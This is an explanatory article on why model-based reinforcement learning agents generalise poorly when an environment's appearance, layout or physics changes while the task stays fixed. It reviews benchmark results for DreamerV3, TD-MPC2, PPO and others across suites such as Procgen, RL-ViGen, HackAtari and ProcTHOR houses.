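# Why model-based reinforcement learning agents fail when an environment's details change and the task does not

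## How a model-based agent learns, and which details can change

Model-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to predict the results of its actions and uses the predictions to decide what to do. Predictive models for control go back to the 1960s and 1970s (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026, *stable-worldmodel*), though engineers then mostly wrote them by hand, as equations or simulators. Agents now use neural networks to learn these models from raw data, often camera images.

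Model-based learning is attractive partly because an agent that can practice inside a model needs less practice in the real environment. It also offers flexibility. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, describe a key promise of the approach as the possibility that an agent could use its internal model to make predictions in environments it has never encountered. For years it was hard to tell whether agents could do this, because the most popular benchmarks for model-based agents used identical environments for training and testing. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, find the same setup across much of reinforcement learning and link it to policies that perform badly after even slight changes to the environment.

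### States, actions and returns

Picture a small wheeled robot in a simulated house. Its task is to reach the bed.

At every time step the environment is in some state, which specifies where the robot is, which way it faces and where everything else is. The robot takes an action, which can be turning left, turning right or rolling forward one cell. A transition function determines the next state, possibly with some randomness, and a reward function gives the robot a number, such as 1 when it reaches the bed and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run, from the front door until the robot reaches the bed or runs out of time. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. This set-up is called a Markov decision process, "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

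Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with the highest expected return. The return from time $t$ adds up all the rewards still to come, each shrunk according to how long it takes to arrive:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17, so the shorter route has the higher return. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from it.

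The robot receives an observation, a picture from its camera, rather than the state itself. One picture of a door may match several places in the house, each calling for a different action. Most agents therefore keep a running summary of their situation, called the latent state, and update it at each step from the old summary, the last action and the new picture. The latent state is a vector of numbers. The encoder is the network that turns a picture into such numbers.

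### The learning loop

A model-free agent learns a policy, or the values of actions, directly from its experience. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish model-based agents by how they can access states. In the house, the robot has to continue from wherever its last action left it, but in a model it can return to the same state as often as it likes and try a different action each time. Their definition also includes programs such as AlphaZero, which is given the rules of chess, whereas a robot in an unfamiliar house has to learn its model.

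Learning runs in a cycle. The agent acts, poorly at first, and stores every observation, action and reward in a replay buffer. It uses samples from that buffer to train the encoder and the dynamics model, the network that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The encoder, the dynamics model and any predictors of reward, value or images together make up the world model. As its predictions improve, the agent chooses better actions, the robot reaches new parts of the house, and the new data go into the buffer.

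Training the dynamics model is ordinary supervised learning: the input is a state and an action, the correct answer is the state that followed. The simplest version is a table of counts,

$$\hat{T}(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{\sum_{s''} n(s,a,s'')},$$

where $n(s,a,s')$ is the number of times that action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$. Such a table is blank for any state the robot has never visited. A neural network has no blanks. It returns a prediction for every input, including pictures of rooms it has never processed, and nothing in the prediction itself marks it as a guess.

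The agent can use the finished model in two ways. The first is to plan each time it has to act. The simplest planner samples a few hundred random action sequences, runs each one through the dynamics model, adds up the predicted rewards and keeps the best sequence. Better planners then draw more samples close to the sequences that scored well. Many planners carry out only the first action and plan again from the next observation, which is called model predictive control. The second way is to train a policy in advance on imagined rollouts, which are sequences of states that the world model generates and that never occurred in the environment. The trained policy can then choose an action immediately.

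*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamerV3, an agent that works the second way. Its world model encodes the camera image into a latent state and predicts the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode continues. It also reconstructs the image from the latent state, which forces the latent state to keep what the camera saw. An actor network (the policy) learns from imagined 16-step rollouts that start from remembered situations, and a critic network estimates the rewards beyond those steps. The actor chooses its actions in the environment without any lookahead.

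In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) train MuZero's model to predict only the reward, the value and the policy. The model never reconstructs observations, and its latent states need not resemble the real state of the game as long as those three predictions are accurate. Before each move, MuZero uses the model to build a tree of possible futures, concentrating on the promising branches. It uses the search result both to pick the move and to train the policy.

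TD-MPC2 suits machines whose actions are continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint. Like MuZero it has no image decoder, but Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, add a further demand: the predicted latent state must match what the encoder will produce from the actual next observation. The agent plans at every step over short action sequences of length $H$ and scores each of them by

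$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H),$$

where $z_h$ is the predicted latent state after $h$ steps, $R$ the predicted reward, and $Q$ a learned estimate of everything that lies beyond the horizon. A learned policy proposes some of the candidate sequences, so the planner does not start from nothing.

All three learn more from each real step than an agent that trains on each transition once and then discards it. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the usual argument: a model-free agent has only the data it collected, while a model-based agent can generate more from its model if the model is accurate enough. Many model-free agents also reuse data by training repeatedly on a replay buffer, which Moerland and colleagues describe as close to being a model itself, a table of stored transitions. A learned dynamics model can also make predictions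 about actions the agent hasn't tried. If a robot has only ever turned left in a hallway, its buffer contains only left turns, but the model can still produce a prediction for a right turn. A variant of MuZero reuses old data by rerunning its search over stored games with the latest network and training on the improved results. In DreamerV3, the number of training updates per real step can be raised to use more computing time and less experience.

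Researchers call this sample efficiency. But an agent that practises mostly inside a model also picks up the model's errors, and this model has data from only one house.

### Contexts and the generalisation gap

To say precisely what it means for details to change while the task stays the same, Kirk and colleagues use the contextual Markov decision process, which Hallak and colleagues introduced in 2015. It adds one ingredient to the ordinary kind: a context $c$, which stays constant within an episode and may differ between episodes. The context fixes how states look, how they follow one another and what they pay:

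$$o_t = \phi(s_t, c), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, c), \qquad r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, c).$$

Here $\phi$ is the observation function, $T$ the transition function and $R$ the reward function. The context also determines where episodes begin, and only the set of available actions is the same in every context. For the robot, each context is a house with its own wallpaper, furniture and floor. The robot usually isn't told which house it is in, so it has to infer what it needs to know about the context from its observations.

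An experimenter picks a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. Zero-shot generalisation is the agent's performance in the test contexts with no further training there. The agent's weights stay frozen, but an agent with memory may still adjust within the episode. For example, if a robot skids in the first metre of a hallway and its latent state keeps track of the skid, it can brake earlier in the second metre.

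Write $\mathbf{R}(\pi, C)$ for the return that policy $\pi$ earns on average over the contexts in a set $C$. The generalisation gap is then

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbf{R}(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - \mathbf{R}(\pi, C_{\text{test}}).$$

Suppose the robot scores 0.9 on average in training houses and 0.6 in new ones, a gap of 0.3. A robot that wanders at random and scores 0.1 in both has a gap of zero, but it doesn't generalise well. The gap also misleads when the test houses are easier or harder than the training ones. Kirk and colleagues therefore want test performance reported first, with the gap beside it. They consider the gap useful when predictability matters more than the average score. For example, someone about to deploy a robot may prefer one whose results hold steady over one that scores higher but drops further.

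### The same house, repainted, rearranged and polished

Say the robot has learned to reach the bed in one house and does it without fail. Then the owners paint the hallway green.

Only the observation function $\phi$ has changed. Every wall stands where it stood, rolling forward still covers one cell, and the bed still pays 1. The burden falls on the encoder, which must now produce from a green picture the latent state it used to produce from a white one. For every state $s$ and any two paint schemes $c$ and $c'$, an encoder $e$ that ignores paint would satisfy

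$$e(\phi(s, c)) = e(\phi(s, c')).$$

This property is called invariance. If the encoder is not invariant to a change, the dynamics model receives a vector unlike any it trained on and predicts badly, and the planner or policy acts on that prediction. To an observer, the robot appears to have lost its learned ability to move, although its dynamics model is unchanged.

Next the owners restore the paint and move the furniture. A wardrobe that stood against the bedroom wall now blocks the direct way in. Which function this changes depends partly on what the state records. If the state records only the robot's own position, the transition function has changed, since rolling forward now fails in one cell and succeeds in another where it used to fail. If the state includes the position of every object, the transition function is the same and the episode starts in a new state, which is how Kirk and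 colleagues classify it. In both cases the camera's view changes too. The encoder could ignore the new paint, but it has to register the wardrobe's new position because that affects where the robot can go. The dynamics model then has to predict a collision in a spot where none has happened before. If both succeed, a planner can find the detour. A policy without lookahead is less likely to find it if it learned the old route as a fixed series of turns.

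Finally, the furniture goes back and someone polishes the floor. This changes the transition function everywhere, because the robot now slides after it brakes. The images can be the same as in training, so an encoder that works on single images may be correct and the agent will still overshoot the bedroom door. The dynamics model has to account for the change, and to do so it needs information about recent motion in the latent state, because a single image may not show that a floor is slippery.

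These are changes of appearance, arrangement and physics. Outside the toy house, they tend to occur together. A self-driving car in a new city faces unfamiliar streets, and the weather alters both what its camera records and how its tyres grip. Other authors group the changes in similar ways under different names. Maes and colleagues use visual, geometric and physical factors. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, divide the changes differently, and their terms can be confusing. Their "physical context" means layout, geometry and location, so it includes a moved wardrobe. They place the rules of motion, which a polished floor alters, under "behavioral" context.

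A change of task affects different parts of the agent. If the owners decide that the robot should now go to the fridge, the rule for rewards is new, and an agent that still rolls to the bed is pursuing the old goal rather than misjudging the house. Its encoder and dynamics model may still work as well as before, while its reward predictor, values and policy are out of date, which is nearly the reverse of what happens in the repainted hallway. Anand and colleagues class a change of task under task generalisation, which they distinguish from procedural generalisation, where layout and rendering vary but the logic of the world and its rewards stays the same. A moved bed is a case of procedural generalisation, because the rule is still "reach the bed" and the robot can see where the bed is, even though different coordinates now earn the reward.

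### Two rules that fit the same data

A dynamics model that is perfect in one house can go wrong when a wardrobe moves, because more than one rule can fit the data it learned from. Suppose a robot's bedroom is divided into a grid, with the wardrobe in cell (4, 7). Each time the robot tried to roll forward from (4, 6) while facing the wardrobe, it stayed put. Its other attempts, on open floor, succeeded. At least two rules fit this record.

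The coordinate rule: rolling forward moves the robot one cell, except from (4, 6) towards (4, 7), where it stays put.

The obstacle rule: rolling forward moves the robot one cell, unless something stands in the cell ahead.

In the training house, both rules predict every step the robot can take with zero error, so more steps in the same room would not distinguish them. If the wardrobe is moved to (2, 3), the coordinate rule wrongly predicts that the robot will get stuck at (4, 6), where the floor is now clear, and that it will pass from (2, 2) straight through the wardrobe. The obstacle rule predicts correctly in both places.

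Both rules fit the data equally well, so which one the agent learns depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner settle on one of several equally good fits. This bias can come from the structure of the network, the training signal or the form of the input. Mesbah and Wu give a clear example of the last. If an entire room is moved sideways with its furniture, every global coordinate in it changes, but "forward" works as it did before. A robot that receives only its global coordinates has to express what it learned in terms of those numbers. One that receives the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead can learn the obstacle rule much more easily. Training in a second house, with the wardrobe elsewhere, would help for a different reason, because the existing coordinate rule would start to make errors and training would penalise them.

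No bias is right for every change. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a result about search and optimisation, and warn that better generalisation in some settings could mean worse generalisation in others. An encoder that discards colour will cope with any paint the owners choose, but the robot will fall down the cellar stairs if the only sign of them is a strip of red tape on the floor.

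## How benchmarks change the details and keep the task

To find out whether a robot has learned the coordinate rule or the obstacle rule, someone has to move the wardrobe. Benchmarks for generalisation make similar changes in simulators and video games, and their designers put much of their work into making sure that a fall in score has only one likely cause.

### Building a test

The DeepMind Control Suite is a standard set of simulated bodies that have to walk, balance a pole or catch a ball. Grigsby and Qi (2020) gave it new graphics in *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*. A number they call the visual seed sets the floor texture, the background photograph, the colour of the body, the lighting and a camera position within a small range. A separate number, the dynamics seed, sets the body's starting position. The physics stays the same, so the simulator can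 draw one sequence of states in millions of ways.

Grigsby and Qi trained three model-free agents on six tasks with the ordinary graphics, then tested them with 100 new visual styles. On the walking task, the best agent's score fell from 919 to 28 out of 1,000. Scores held up best on pole balancing, where the same agent still fell from 987 to 219. Across all tasks, the agents lost between 74% and 100% of their training scores.

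A collapse like that could mean that the agents depended on the old look, or that the new looks hide something the agents need, such as a grey leg against grey gravel. To find out, Grigsby and Qi trained fresh agents in the altered graphics. Two of the three methods learned to walk in every look they tried, and the third collapsed early in one of them. Over more than 60 looks of the ball-catching task, the new graphics were slightly harder to learn from than the original, but the difference was too small to explain the transferred agents' loss of 85% or more on that task.

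Retraining an agent in the changed environment shows how high a score could be. A low baseline is also useful, because an agent that moves at random often earns some points. In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) measured this baseline with a "blind" agent whose camera they turned to face backwards.

### Transfer, and training amid distractors

The meaning of a score depends on when the agent first sees the change. In a transfer test, which measures zero-shot generalisation, the agent sees the new contexts only at test time. If every hallway in the robot's training data was white, nothing in the data shows that the colour is irrelevant, so the result depends on the robot's inductive bias.

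Suppose instead that a television plays in the hallway during both training and testing. The training data now contain evidence that the television is irrelevant, because its programmes change without affecting the rewards. The agent has to learn this while it is also learning to move. In this setting, called training amid distractors, the contexts are the same in training and testing, so the generalisation gap is close to zero by design. A low score means that the agent never learned the task well.

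Stone and colleagues varied the appearance of six control tasks without changing the tasks themselves. They could recolour every object, move the camera or play videos in the background, and they set the strength of each change on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes either stayed fixed for an episode or shifted smoothly from frame to frame. In the transfer test, where agents faced changes they had not trained on, the best agents lost half their score at 0.6 on the colour scale and at 0.2 on the camera scale. They also lost half their score when a new video was blended into the original background at less than 10% opacity.

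Training with the distractors helped a good deal with changes in background and somewhat with changes in camera, but not with changes in colour. As Stone and colleagues added training videos, the task became harder to learn and scores with those videos fell, while scores with unseen videos rose and then levelled off.

They also trained agents with all three distractors at once. One of the strongest agents used QT-Opt, a model-free method, with random cropping, which shifts each training image slightly. With the distractors moving at their "easy" setting, it kept 80% of its normal score when only the camera varied, 97% when only colours did and 87% when only backgrounds did. If these effects were independent, it should have kept about 68% with all three together, but it kept 42%. At the "medium" setting with moving distractors, the agents barely beat the blind one. Testing changes one at a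 time can therefore underestimate the effect of several at once, though a combined test can't show which change lowered the score.

All of Stone and colleagues' agents were model-free, but the distinction matters as much for world models. Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) point out in *VIGOR* that methods for teaching world models to discard irrelevant detail typically rely on seeing distractors in training or adapting at test time. Success under those conditions is not evidence of zero-shot generalisation.

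### New levels, new scenes and new physics

Unlike the control suites, Procgen gets its variety from a program that writes new levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built 16 video games whose generator decides the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. Under the usual protocol, which *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) follows, an agent trains on the first 200 levels for 25 million steps and then plays levels from the generator's full range. Individual levels differ in difficulty, but the training and test levels come from the same generator, so the test set as a whole shouldn't be much harder. Appearance and arrangement change together, so the score doesn't separate their effects.

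The DMControl Generalization Benchmark changes the colours in the control tasks or adds video backgrounds. In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) write that researchers sometimes treat it as a gold standard, and worry that the field is overfitting its methods to a few narrow tests. Their suite covers walking robots, robot arms, a dexterous hand, driving and indoor navigation. It can change the appearance, lighting, camera view and scene layout, or replace the robot's body with a different model. Agents train in one fixed scene and are tested on the changed versions without further training. Yuan and colleagues tested eight agents, none of them model-based, and no agent performed best in every setting.

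Park and colleagues later ran model-based agents under the same protocol on six control tasks and four robot-arm tasks, with seven kinds of visual change and ten training runs for each agent. On the control tasks, TD-MPC2 averaged 599, DreamerV3 averaged 635, and the best model-free baseline, SRM, averaged 752. On the arm tasks, they averaged 40, 64 and 92 respectively.

Park and colleagues take TD-MPC2's last place among the baselines as a sign that planning in a latent space is especially fragile. But the comparison is not quite even, because SRM was designed to withstand visual changes and TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 were not. DrQ-v2, a model-free agent that was not designed for such changes either, is a closer match. It averaged 626 on the control tasks and 41 on the arm tasks. TD-MPC2 did a little worse than DrQ-v2 on the control tasks and matched it on the arm tasks, while DreamerV3 did slightly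 better on the control tasks and clearly better on the arm tasks. These averages don't support a general claim that world models transfer worse.

Most of these suites do not vary physics, but CARL lets the experimenter set constants such as gravity, mass or length in familiar control tasks. In May 2026 Maes and colleagues released stable-worldmodel, a platform for testing world models. It has separate controls for visual factors (colours, lighting, textures, occlusions) and physical ones (masses, friction, dynamics), and its environments range from pole balancing to Atari games. When a simulator's internals are inaccessible, as with Atari, the platform can still alter the image before it reaches the agent, which can change how a wall looks but not where it is in the game.

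### New objects in a survival game

Crafter is a small two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent gathers wood and stone, fights zombies and makes the series of tools it needs to mine a diamond. The score combines how often the agent unlocks each of 22 achievements, with extra weight on the rare ones. The terrain changes in every episode, but trees always look the same.

*Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game* (Stanić, Tang and colleagues, 2022) introduces CrafterOOD, a set of 15 altered versions of the game Crafter. In some of them, common objects such as trees, cows and zombies come in four different looks. The agent trains mostly or entirely on one look and is tested only on the other three. A standard agent using PPO, a popular model-free algorithm, scored 10.5 in training and 7.3 in the test when it trained on only one look. When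 each of the other three looks made up 16% of the objects in training, the agent scored 9.9 in training and 10.0 in the test.

The score of 7.3 overstates the agent's robustness. Water and iron keep their usual appearance, so an agent can earn points from them without recognising any new objects. Stanić and colleagues think that agents in this condition rely on luck and on whatever hasn't changed.

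Other versions change the number of objects, and these are harder to interpret because they also change how difficult the world is. The same kind of agent scored 14.6 when it was trained and tested in a world with four times the usual resources and few enemies. It then scored 3.0 in a world with about a sixteenth of those resources and sixteen times as many enemies, where any agent would do worse. Agents trained in the ordinary world mostly scored higher when the test world was easier. Stanić and colleagues trained no agents in the hard world, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 14.6 to 3.0 a better agent could have avoided.

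The study tested no model-based agent on the altered versions of Crafter. It reports results for DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, only on ordinary Crafter, where DreamerV2 scored 10.0 and a carefully tuned PPO agent scored 10.3.

### Games made easier

Most of HackAtari's changes make the game easier, so if an agent's score drops after one of these changes, added difficulty can't be the reason. If a change made the game harder, a drop could mean that the agent had learned the wrong thing or just that the game was harder.

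*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes Atari games by editing the console's memory while a game is running, because the games' source code is not public. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them to zero turns every car black. Finding the right cell can take more work. In *Pong*, two cells store the position of the opponent's paddle, but the game overwrites one of them at every step, so the edit has to be made to the other. The collection has grown from 50 variants of 16 games to more than 224 variants of over 33 games.

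In *Pong*, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. The rules "follow the ball" and "follow the opponent" therefore produce nearly the same moves during training, much like the obstacle rule and the coordinate rule. Heat maps of the pixels that influence the agent don't show which rule it learned, because they highlight the ball and both paddles under either rule.

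In the "lazy enemy" variant of *Pong*, the opponent's paddle freezes after it returns the ball. This does not disadvantage a player who watches the ball. A PPO agent trained on ordinary *Pong* won that game by 16 points but lost the variant by almost 13. A PPO agent trained on the variant from the start won it by 18, so the variant is still winnable.

Delfosse and colleagues repeated this check on other games, with mixed results. In *Ms. Pac-Man* with a new maze, the transferred agent's score fell from 2,312 points to 456, while an agent trained in the new maze reached 2,228. But in *Donkey Kong* without barrels and *Kangaroo* without monkeys or falling coconuts, PPO scored zero even when it trained on the variant. People did very well at both. In the original *Kangaroo*, a player can earn points by punching monkeys or by climbing up to rescue the young kangaroo. Removing the monkeys makes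 the game trivial for a person who understands the aim. But an agent that scored by punching monkeys can no longer earn those points, so this variant is closer to a change in reward than to a change in surroundings.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports an online study that tested whether the simplified games really are simpler, using 15 games and one variant of each. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 when describing the study but 134 in the results. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 while the researchers recorded the score, and then played the variant for 15. Human scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, most of them steeply. They fell slightly on *Bank Heist*, where the variant adds police cars but also gives a larger reward for each robbery,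 and noticeably on *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the maze is new. Scores on a changed *Ms. Pac-Man* maze rose in a small earlier trial by Delfosse and colleagues, so it isn't clear whether this change makes the game easier or harder.

The agents mostly got worse. IMPALA, a model-free method that learns from many copies of a game at once, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel-based agents lost more. IMPALA still scored above expert humans on average over a larger set of variants because it had started so far above them. Agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels and act through decision trees did better, losing about 20% overall. Simple recolouring hardly affects such agents, but many gameplay changes still do.

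Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning agents systematically rely on shortcuts. The evidence is strong for *Pong* but weaker where a variant removes a source of points. The comparison with people also somewhat favours the people, who had practised for about half an hour before reaching the variant and could keep learning during their 15 minutes in it, while the agents' weights were frozen. But that advantage doesn't account for the agents' results, which were often much worse in games that people found easier.

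Neither HackAtari paper tested a model-based agent on the variants, and no later work seems to have done so. It is therefore unknown whether a learned dynamics model would help with a frozen paddle. It might fail in the same way, since a model trained on ordinary *Pong* has only had to predict a paddle that follows the ball.

### One puzzle, many pictures

*Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) tests DreamerV3 and isolates appearance more cleanly than any of the other suites. It uses the familiar puzzle with eight sliding tiles and one gap, and puts a piece of a photograph on each tile. The researchers draw a pool of photographs before training, and each episode uses one of them. The moves and rewards are the same for every photograph. Half of the possible tile arrangements can't be solved, so the program checks each starting position and swaps two tiles if it is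 unsolvable.

A new picture therefore needs no more moves than an old one, but it does need a different kind of knowledge. An agent trained on a single picture can memorise where each piece belongs. With an unfamiliar picture, it has to work out from the pieces what the whole should look like, as in a jigsaw. There are no human scores to measure how much harder that is.

DreamerV3 did well in training. It needed 0.42 million steps to reach an 80% success rate with one picture and 1.44 million with ten, while PPO needed 1.75 million and 9.73 million. SAC, another model-free algorithm, was a little faster than DreamerV3 with one picture (0.33 million) and slower with ten (2.03 million). De Oliveira and colleagues write that DreamerV3 beat every variant of PPO and SAC at all pool sizes, but in their own figures SAC with simple image augmentation, which trains on recoloured copies of the pictures,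 was faster at every size and needed only 0.82 million steps with ten pictures.

DreamerV3's advantage over plain SAC and PPO shows in the larger pools. These are the success rates after at most 10 million steps of training, on the same pictures used in training:

| Pictures in the pool | PPO | SAC | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 98% | 100% |
| 30 | not reported | 47% | 99% |
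| 50 | not reported | 7% | 87% |
| 100 | not reported | not reported | 29% |

DreamerV3's world model helped it cope with more variety within limits, but in preliminary runs with pools of 10,000 to 20,000 pictures, it learned nothing useful. It learned more slowly at every pool size tested when trained without the signal from reconstructing the image.

The PPO and SAC agents failed almost completely on unseen photographs. No version averaged above 1.3% success, and de Oliveira and colleagues attribute the rare successes to puzzles that happened to start nearly solved. The same agents did much better on altered copies of their training photographs, where plain SAC trained on one photograph succeeded 45% of the time. The main text also lists DreamerV3 among the agents that scored near zero on unseen photographs, but the team explains in an appendix that complications in DreamerV3's code prevented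 them from computing those rates. The paper therefore supports the near-zero result for PPO and SAC but not for DreamerV3.

### Where the scores mislead

Most of these suites came out with results for model-free agents only.

| Suite | What changes | When the agent meets the change | Model-based agents tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen | Layout, artwork, positions of objects | At test, after 200 training levels | MuZero, in later work |
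| DeepMind Control Remastered | Textures, colours, lighting, camera | At test | None at release |
| Distracting Control Suite | Colours, camera, video backgrounds | At test or throughout training | None at release |
| DMControl Generalization Benchmark | Colours, video backgrounds | At test | DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, through RL-ViGen's extension of it |
| RL-ViGen | Looks, lighting, camera, layout, robot body | At test | None at release; DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 later, on visual changes |
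| CARL | Physical constants | At test or throughout training | A version of Dreamer, in later work |
| CrafterOOD | Looks and numbers of objects | At test, sometimes after rare exposure | None at release |
| HackAtari | Colours, behaviour of objects, mazes | At test | None |
| Sliding Puzzles Gym | Picture on the tiles | Throughout training, then new ones at test | DreamerV3, in training only |
| stable-worldmodel | Visual and physical factors, separately | At test | Built for world models |

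Most of the changes alter more than their short descriptions suggest. To test new layouts, RL-ViGen trains driving agents on motorways and then tests them on narrow roads, in tunnels and at roundabouts, in heavy rain at sunset. Every agent did badly, perhaps because of the layout, the rain or the light, or because roundabouts are harder to drive than motorways. Yuan and colleagues interpret the result as a failure to cope with new scene structures. They may well be right, but their test can't distinguish between these causes.

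Mesbah and Wu had a milder version of the same problem. They trained world models in one room of a four-room grid and tested them in the others, which changed both the robot's location and the layout around it. So they added one test that changes only the room's location and another that changes only its layout. A test is fair only if the agent can observe what has changed, and a robot that receives only its coordinates has no information about where the new obstacles are. Even an ideal model would therefore make some errors on the layout test.

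A mean score can mislead even when a benchmark changes only the details and keeps the task. In Park and colleagues' tests on robot-arm tasks, TD-MPC2 had a mean score of 40, but its interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, was 1.7. The mean makes the agent look weak but functional, although it was close to useless in the typical case. The best quarter of its results must have averaged more than 150 to raise the mean to 40.

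An agent that ignores its camera can also score reasonably well in a changed environment. In RL-ViGen's driving tests, the model-free agent DrQ performed surprisingly well as the weather got worse. Yuan and colleagues suspect that its training had collapsed, leaving it with much the same distribution of actions whatever the image showed of the weather or the road.

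## Changing one visual property at a time

Two studies from 2026 tested model-based agents by changing one visual property at a time, whereas RL-ViGen's driving tests changed the road, the weather and the light together.

### Five houses and their altered copies

The repainted hallway is close to a real experiment. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) trained agents to find a bed, a fridge or a television in five houses from ProcTHOR, a collection of computer-generated homes for simulated robots. The agent has a camera with a 90-degree view, and it can roll forward 25 centimetres, turn by 30 degrees or tilt the camera. It has 200 steps to get within 1.5 metres of the goal with the goal in view. The reward is 10 for success, plus 1 for every metre the agent gets closer, minus a little for each step.

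The researchers then made altered copies of each house. They could change the surfaces (walls, floors and ceilings), the lighting, the sky, the goal object, the other objects, or the clutter on tables and shelves. The floor plan, the positions of the objects and the 25 starting poses stayed the same, and a check in the simulator confirmed that agents could reach exactly the same spots on the floor. Swapping an object, such as one bed for another, changes its shape as well as its colour, so this change isn't purely visual.

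Srivastava and colleagues trained eight types of agent. Five were versions of the model-free algorithm PPO: a plain one, one that trained on images with randomly shifted colours and brightness, and three that each used a different frozen encoder (I-JEPA, MAE or DINOv2) that other researchers had trained on large image collections. The other three types were DreamerV3, TD-MPC2, and TD-MPC2 with the frozen DINOv2 encoder. Five agents of each type trained in each house, 200 in all, for 300,000 steps each, and none trained in an altered copy.

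The table shows success rates in the training house, after the full change (everything at once), and after two of the single changes. The single-change columns leave out runs that never learned the training house. The last column covers only the four houses where the researchers had a suitable replacement for the goal.

| Agent | Training house | Full change | New surfaces only | New goal object only |
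|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| PPO with image augmentation | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| PPO on I-JEPA | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| PPO on MAE | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| PPO on DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| TD-MPC2 on DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Every type of agent scored lower under the full change. DreamerV3's scores appear to have fallen the least, but five of its 25 runs never learned the training house, so their scores had little room to fall. The other 20 scored 0.91 in that house. DreamerV3 probably needed more training, since nine runs were still failing at 150,000 steps.

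Image augmentation gave PPO little lasting benefit in changed houses. Halfway through training, PPO with augmentation succeeded 47% of the time in houses where everything except the clutter had changed, compared with 27% for plain PPO. By the end, the augmented agent's success rate had risen from 84% to 93% in the training house but fallen to 35% in the changed houses, too close to plain PPO's 29% to be a reliable difference.

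### Why new surfaces do the most harm

Averaged over all eight types, new surfaces alone cut success from 0.94 to 0.66. No other single change took it below 0.86, and clutter had no measurable effect. Srivastava and colleagues point out that surfaces fill most of the picture and that all their agents encode the whole picture, so a new wall colour enters the latent state along with the bed.

Another explanation, which they also acknowledge, is that each agent learned a single house with the goal always in the same place, so it could rely on colour to find its way. If only the hallway is blue, "turn left at the blue wall" is a good rule, and like the coordinate rule, it works until a detail changes. For PPO, which receives one frame at a time and has no memory, colour may be the only thing that distinguishes one bare corner from another. Repainting the walls would then remove information the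 agent needed, and it could not tell where it was even if its encoder recognised every wall and doorway perfectly.

The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also didn't include new agents trained in the altered environment, as Grigsby and Qi's did, so it can't rule out that some of the new surfaces make the goal harder to see.

The harm varied a great deal from house to house:

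| House | Goal | Colour shift from new surfaces | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Fridge | 8.3 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| P1 | Bed | 70.7 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| P2 | Bed | 23.6 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| P3 | Bed | 26.8 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| P4 | Television | 8.5 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

Under the full change, no type of agent scored above 0.50 in P3, including TD-MPC2 on DINOv2, which had a perfect score before the change. In P2, the same agent kept a perfect or nearly perfect score, and even plain PPO scored 0.79. Each house has only one repaint, so it is unclear whether P3 is a difficult house or its repaint was unusually hard. The average over five houses that differ this much is rough, but changing the surfaces remains the most harmful change whichever house is left out.

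### A different bed, and how far the picture moved

Plain PPO also fails more often when the goal object changes. Its success fell from 0.94 to 0.58, about as much as with new surfaces, although the object takes up a small part of the picture. The new object's shape doesn't explain this drop. The shape made the largest difference in P0, where the new fridge changed the distance to the goal by up to 49 centimetres, but TD-MPC2 stayed at 0.99 in that house while PPO fell from 0.94 to 0.33.

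Srivastava and colleagues conclude that PPO had learned to recognise only one particular object as the goal. This fits the training, in which "bed" always meant the same bed. It is less clear that the agents that kept succeeding had learned what beds look like in general. They only had to come near the goal with it in view, and they had no action for announcing that they had found it, so an agent that had memorised the way to the bedroom could succeed without recognising the bed.

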